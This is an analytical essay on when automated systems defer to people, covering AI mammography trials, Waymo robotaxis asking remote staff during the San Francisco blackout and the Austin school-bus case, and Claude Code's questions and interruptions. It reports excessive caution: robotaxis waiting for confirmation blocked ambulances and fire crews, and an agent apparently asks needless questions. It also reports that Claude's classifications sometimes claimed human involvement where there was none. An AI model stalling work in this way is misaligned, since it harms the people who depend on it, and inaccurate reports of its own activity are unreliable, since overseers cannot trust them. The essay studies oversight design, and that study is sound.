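An examination counted as part of the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's software. For 59% of the group, only one did. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use it, and some read the normal-tagged examinations with the AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did so because Vara's software could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because consensus meetings were easier when everyone had used the same program.

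This habit left the control group with more of the suspicious examinations, and so with more cancers to find. The effect shows up when we divide the study's raw counts by the AI's prediction, which the software computed for both groups:

| AI's prediction | Group | Examinations | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AI | 154,891 | 0.13 | 12.3 |
| Normal | Control | 107,164 | 0.23 | 10.8 |
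| Not normal | AI | 105,848 | 15.7 | 91.6 |
| Not normal | Control | 93,915 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| All | AI | 260,739 | 6.4 | 44.5 |
| All | Control | 201,079 | 6.0 | 38.4 |

The AI group's detection rate was only slightly higher overall, but 25% higher among examinations not tagged normal. To correct the comparison, the PRAIM researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, given the AI's prediction and which radiologists read it. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. After this correction, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

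The recall result depends heavily on the correction. In the raw counts, the AI group had more recalls among both the normal-tagged examinations and the others, so adjusting for the AI's prediction can't explain the reversal. The reversal must come from adjusting for who read the examinations, presumably because radiologists who recall many women used the AI more often. The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways with similar results, but an observational study can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

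The "normal" tag may also lead radiologists to look less carefully and miss cancers. In the table, radiologists in the AI group found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations, compared with 0.23 in the control group. However, the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with this tag, and the detection rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers in groups that were not randomly assigned.

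About 60% of the additional cancers detected (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinomas in situ, which are abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so finding and treating them harms her without any benefit.

### MASAI: a randomised trial

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women to two groups at random, so it needed no correction for radiologists' choices. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a different AI, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start, and at the end of each reading they could display the AI's marks on suspicious areas.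 In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, added the results of two years of follow-up:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
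| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The reading workload fell by 44%. The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, and the confidence interval ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of 20% but does not establish a reduction.

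The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so sensitivity with AI is 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so, apart from chance, the control group still has about 65 undetected cancers that will either appear at a later screening or never cause symptoms. Sensitivity counts detecting either kind as a success. Reassuringly, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and each group had three low-grade in situ cancers.

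The trial also does not show which part of the arrangement helped, because it changed the number of readers, showed them a risk score and marked suspicious areas all at once. Hernström and colleagues hoped the scores would lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The simulations had held readers' behaviour fixed, so MASAI did not test whether the simulations' predictions were right.

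### Choosing the number of readers and deciding alone

In MASAI the AI never decided whether a woman was healthy. It chose between one radiologist and two, so a cancer with a low score still had one chance of being noticed. The five arrangements below differ mainly in what happens to an examination that the AI considers low-risk:

| Study | Low-risk examinations | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | The AI clears them | Simulation |
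| CoDoC | The AI decides where it is likely to do better | Simulation |
| PRAIM | Radiologists read them, with a "normal" tag if they use the AI | Observation of clinics |
| MASAI | One radiologist reads them | Randomised trial |
| Spanish trial | The AI clears them | Comparison of two strategies on the same women |

The Spanish trial came closest to letting the AI decide alone. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists in its AI strategy read only about a third of examinations. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by almost as much. All the women also had standard double reading, so nobody had to rely on the AI's clearance.

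PRAIM's researchers calculated that if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. But the calculation counts only cancers that screening found, and assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before, although cancer would be more than twice as common among them. In Inside Precision Medicine, Alexander Katalinic, one of the researchers, suggested the smaller step of replacing one of the two readers with AI, perhaps only for examinations tagged normal.

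Some evidence supports replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. AI alone was not clearly worse than two radiologists, with a detection rate between 7% lower and 4% higher.

MASAI's designers told radiologists to recall the women with the very highest risk scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. Automatic recall would have added about 400 recalls to the AI group's 1,110, which shows why the designers kept radiologists in charge.

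### Why one decision at a time works here

A single-step gate is enough when cases are separate, and screening comes close to this. A missed cancer can grow for years, but the designer can include that harm in the penalty for missing it.

Radiologists also have time to review a deferred case. They can read the images after the woman has gone home, ask a colleague, or recall her for an ultrasound. A delay of a few days seldom matters, whereas a person who takes over from an automated car in traffic has only seconds to respond. Women with a normal result return for another screening, usually within two or three years, which gives the programme a second chance to find a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

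Finally, most outcomes become known, because biopsies show whether recalled women have cancer and registries record many of the cancers that appear later. A programme can therefore check its threshold against what happened to patients as well as what radiologists thought.

However, the cases share radiologists, so if deferral changes a radiologist's attention or skill, it could affect every woman whose images that radiologist reads.

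### Cancers that surface later

A woman with a normal result has no biopsy, so a missed cancer goes undetected until it causes symptoms or shows up at her next screening. PRAIM found 45 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, or about one in 5,800, all because a radiologist disagreed with the AI. PRAIM's published results do not include interval cancers, which its researchers expected to need two to three years of follow-up.

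The number could be much larger than 45. If women with a normal tag developed interval cancers at half the rate seen in MASAI's AI group, there would be about 200. Many would not be AI errors, since some cancers grow quickly after screening or don't show on the images. In *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program*, Byng and colleagues examined 2,396 German interval cancers. Reviewers of the earlier mammograms judged that radiologists had overlooked 374 of the cancers and that another 468 had shown minimal signs.

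An AI can also perform well on average but poorly on one type of cancer. In MASAI, screening with AI found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance. The trial did not record ethnicity, so it can't show whether results varied between ethnic groups.

Meanwhile, AI has entered routine use. According to *PRAIM*, an article by Vara, 40% of Germany's screening centres use the company's AI, which processes more than 80,000 mammograms a month. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted reading, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Comparisons over time like this one can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in the same years.

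The software also changes faster than outcomes become known. During PRAIM's 20 months, Vara updated its product ten times and the AI models three times. By the time a clinic learns how many cancers were diagnosed after a "normal" tag, it may already be using a different model from the one that assigned the tags.

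## Deployed agents that stop to ask a person

Unlike a mammogram waiting for a radiologist, a driverless taxi waiting for an answer at a junction blocks the traffic behind it. Requests for help went wrong in two incidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Too many cars requested help at once in San Francisco, and one car in Austin received the wrong answer.

### How a robotaxi asks a question

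Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When the software is unsure what to do, it can send a question to remote assistance staff, who may be in another state. The staff provide information or advice, while the software continues to handle steering, braking and avoiding collisions.

Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. In some cases a car first asks remote staff to confirm that crossing is safe and appropriate, and it waits until someone answers.

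In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that what the car does while it waits could change how we should classify it. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a state with minimal risk, it belongs in level 4 of the standard scale of driving automation, which is for cars that don't depend on a person to take over. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better fit.

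### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The city's account of the day is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency management departments. Together with Waymo's filing, it gives this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark traffic lights detected |
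| 2:18 pm | Firefighters leave for the substation, where a Waymo car blocks traffic and they have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
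| 5:32 pm | Firefighters leave for a burning building, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. Most crossings went well. Waymo reported in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

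In the same eleven hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, meaning the car couldn't proceed without outside help. That is almost two per car and at least 53 hours stationary in total. The total could be much higher, but Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators there were for each car.

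More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to fetch the car. Waymo says that the 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion or other drivers, and that it can't be sure every stopped car needed help. Dividing the stops by the number of crossings therefore wouldn't give a failure rate for dark signals.

City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline staff were a second group of human experts, and they were overloaded at the same time as the first.

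SFMTA warns that these records leave out many incidents, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork, and that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. The backlog can't explain everything, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge in requests.

### Why caution by each car failed for the fleet

Asking for confirmation normally makes sense, because a few seconds' delay is better than a bad crossing. But the rule depends on the cars needing help at different times, and during the blackout hundreds of them had the same reason to ask.

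Waymo has not published how many requests arrived or how many people were answering them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 800 cars are driving, each sends a request once every two hours, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On average, 6.7 requests arrive per minute. If the cars ask for unrelated reasons, fewer than one minute in 100,000 will bring more than 20 requests.

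Now suppose a blackout makes each car ask once for every ten minutes it spends driving. At first, 80 requests arrive per minute, four times what the staff can handle. Cars that are waiting send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once enough of them are standing still. If *W* cars are waiting, this happens when

$$\frac{800-W}{10}=20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=600$$

Three quarters of the fleet is then stuck, and each car waits about 30 minutes for an answer, even though the staff work as fast and accurately as before and every car follows the rule that worked the day before.

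The longer wait also changes whether a car should ask at all. Let *q* be the chance that crossing would be a mistake that remote staff would catch, *H* the harm from such a mistake, *c* the harm from blocking the road for a minute, and *w* the wait in minutes. Asking is worthwhile when

$$qH>cw$$

If the wait grows from ten seconds to 30 minutes, *q* has to be 180 times as high to justify the question. A single-step gate based only on *q* will keep sending questions regardless of the wait. It also leaves out the delay each request adds for the other cars, which the theory of congested experts counts as one of the drawbacks of deferring.

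Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's question doesn't help while the car in front of it is still waiting, so the order of the answers matters as well as their number. Smith suspected that Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests was inadequate. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since introduced a form of triage.

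A long wait can also leave a car unable to act on the answer. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes holiday gridlock in which idling cars ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours.

### Letting the cars go ahead

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there then send fewer requests, which Waymo says lets them cross "more decisively". The company introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and says it is now adapting them to its current scale. The old rule had become outdated because the fleet had grown, although a single crossing was no more dangerous than before.

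In the invented example, the queue would disappear if the cars sent a quarter as many requests or if Waymo had four times as many staff. Reducing requests is much cheaper, since most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Marking the region also replaces hundreds of questions about single junctions with one about the whole area, which a person can check once.

But cars then lose a second opinion at some junctions where something unusual is happening. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive when an officer wants it to wait. Waymo's cars have had trouble with this. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a November 2026 recall over junctions that officers or city workers control by hand, as they may do in an outage. The recall appears to cover the whole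 fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Neither report links the problem to the blackout remedy, but a person might catch this kind of error.

The remedy could also lead many cars to make the same mistake if the region's label is wrong or the four-way-stop rule doesn't suit the conditions. When remote staff answer each car separately, one person's mistake affects one crossing. To judge how much the remedy reduces safety, we would need to know how often on 20 December remote staff told a waiting car not to cross. Neither of Waymo's accounts includes this number.

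The commission took up disruptions again when Waymo applied to expand its service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo on 1 May how it protects riders during major disruptions, found the answer responsive, and approved the expansion on 14 August. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but staff ruled such concerns outside the scope of the application because California's Department of Motor Vehicles oversees safe operation on the road and broader policy belongs in a separate rulemaking. The approval is therefore little evidence of whether the remedy works. In November, the department banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, a separate issue from the blackout.

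Waymo can also take its cars off the road before they all need help. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused service on 18 November after several cars had caused jams on flooded streets. Five days later, it stopped all service in the city ahead of more storms, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). The second decision is a sequence gate for a whole fleet, because Waymo made it while the cars could still get out of the way. During the blackout, Waymo suspended rides almost an hour after requests had surged, when many cars were already stuck.

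### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which means traffic must stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video to reconstruct what happened next, and gives its account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

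An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did.

The car had already acted correctly and would have avoided the violation if it had stayed where it was, but deferring led it to act wrongly.

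The NTSB doesn't report how sure the software was that the signals were active. Suppose it put the chance at 90%, and remote staff answer correctly 98% of the time either way. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 900, and the staff wrongly answer "no" in 18 of these. In the other 100 stops, they correctly answer "no" 98 times. So 18 of the 116 "no" answers are wrong, or about one in six. If a second person checked only the "no" answers, and made errors independently of the first, the number of wrongful passes would fall from 18 to fewer than one. This would take 116 more questions, each usually adding a short delay.

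These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The incident also differs from the earlier violations that led Waymo to recall its software in December 2025. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars in those cases had stopped or were stopping for a school bus when the software classified them as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and they drove on. That explanation does not involve remote staff. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

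Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026, and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The agency has not yet determined what caused them, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many began with a wrong answer from a person.

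### Capacity, accuracy and the question

The two incidents call for different repairs:

| | San Francisco | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them | A worker was available and answered |
| Accuracy | No published evidence of wrong answers | The answer was wrong |
| Question | Each car asked about its own crossing, although the outage affected them all | One question covered both the type of vehicle and the state of its signals |
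| Effect of waiting | Blocked traffic and emergency vehicles | Kept the car in a safe and lawful position |

More staff would have shortened the queues in San Francisco, and better training might have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, but neither would have done much to fix the other problem.

The wording of the Austin question may have mattered too. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. If the car had sent the two questions separately, an answer that contradicted what its cameras showed would have been easier to spot. The NTSB has not said why the worker answered as they did, so we don't know whether different wording would have helped.

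### Coding agents that pause

When a coding agent stops to ask a question, the files stay as they are and usually nobody else is waiting, so the question mainly takes up the user's time and attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Frequent questions can therefore make the expert less accurate, even with only one user and no queue.

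The best public data on how people use such an agent come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn in this study begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes a few months earlier.

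Users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These were the most common reasons:

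| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
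| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval, the kind of pause that matters most before an irreversible action. Many interruptions were not corrections, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how often the agent made mistakes.

Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, and Anthropic can't reliably link actions into whole tasks, so the share of tasks that contain an irreversible action is unknown. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions. Claude made these classifications, and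 checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### What the records leave out

A log of an agent's questions doesn't show what the agent would have done without an answer, so a reader can't tell which questions prevented a serious mistake and which only delayed work the agent would have done correctly anyway. The log also omits cases where the agent should have asked and didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

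Asking more often on hard tasks is only weak evidence of good judgement, because the need for help may rise faster than the rate of asking. Suppose an agent asks for help in 4% of simple turns and 10% of complex ones, but needs it in 2% of simple turns and 30% of complex ones. Its questions could cover every need for help in the simple turns, but at most a third of the needs in the complex ones.

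The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is just as hard to interpret. Experienced users may supervise better, but they may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. Users who approve fewer actions beforehand also have more left to interrupt. And people who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced, so the later figures may cover a different group of users.

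A comparison group would help to separate these explanations. When a coding agent asks a question, a developer could copy the project, let one copy of the agent continue without an answer, and give the other the user's reply. Testing both results would show how much the answer helped. The developer could also do this at a sample of moments when the agent did not ask, giving one copy a person's advice anyway, to find questions the agent should have asked. Software suits this experiment because projects are easy to copy and tests can catch many errors.

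The closest comparison for San Francisco's blackout is the Saturday before, when the power was on and staff identified six incidents, compared with 42 during the blackout. The difference combines the effect of the outage with the effect of the cars' rule for asking a person, and the two can't be separated using the city's records.
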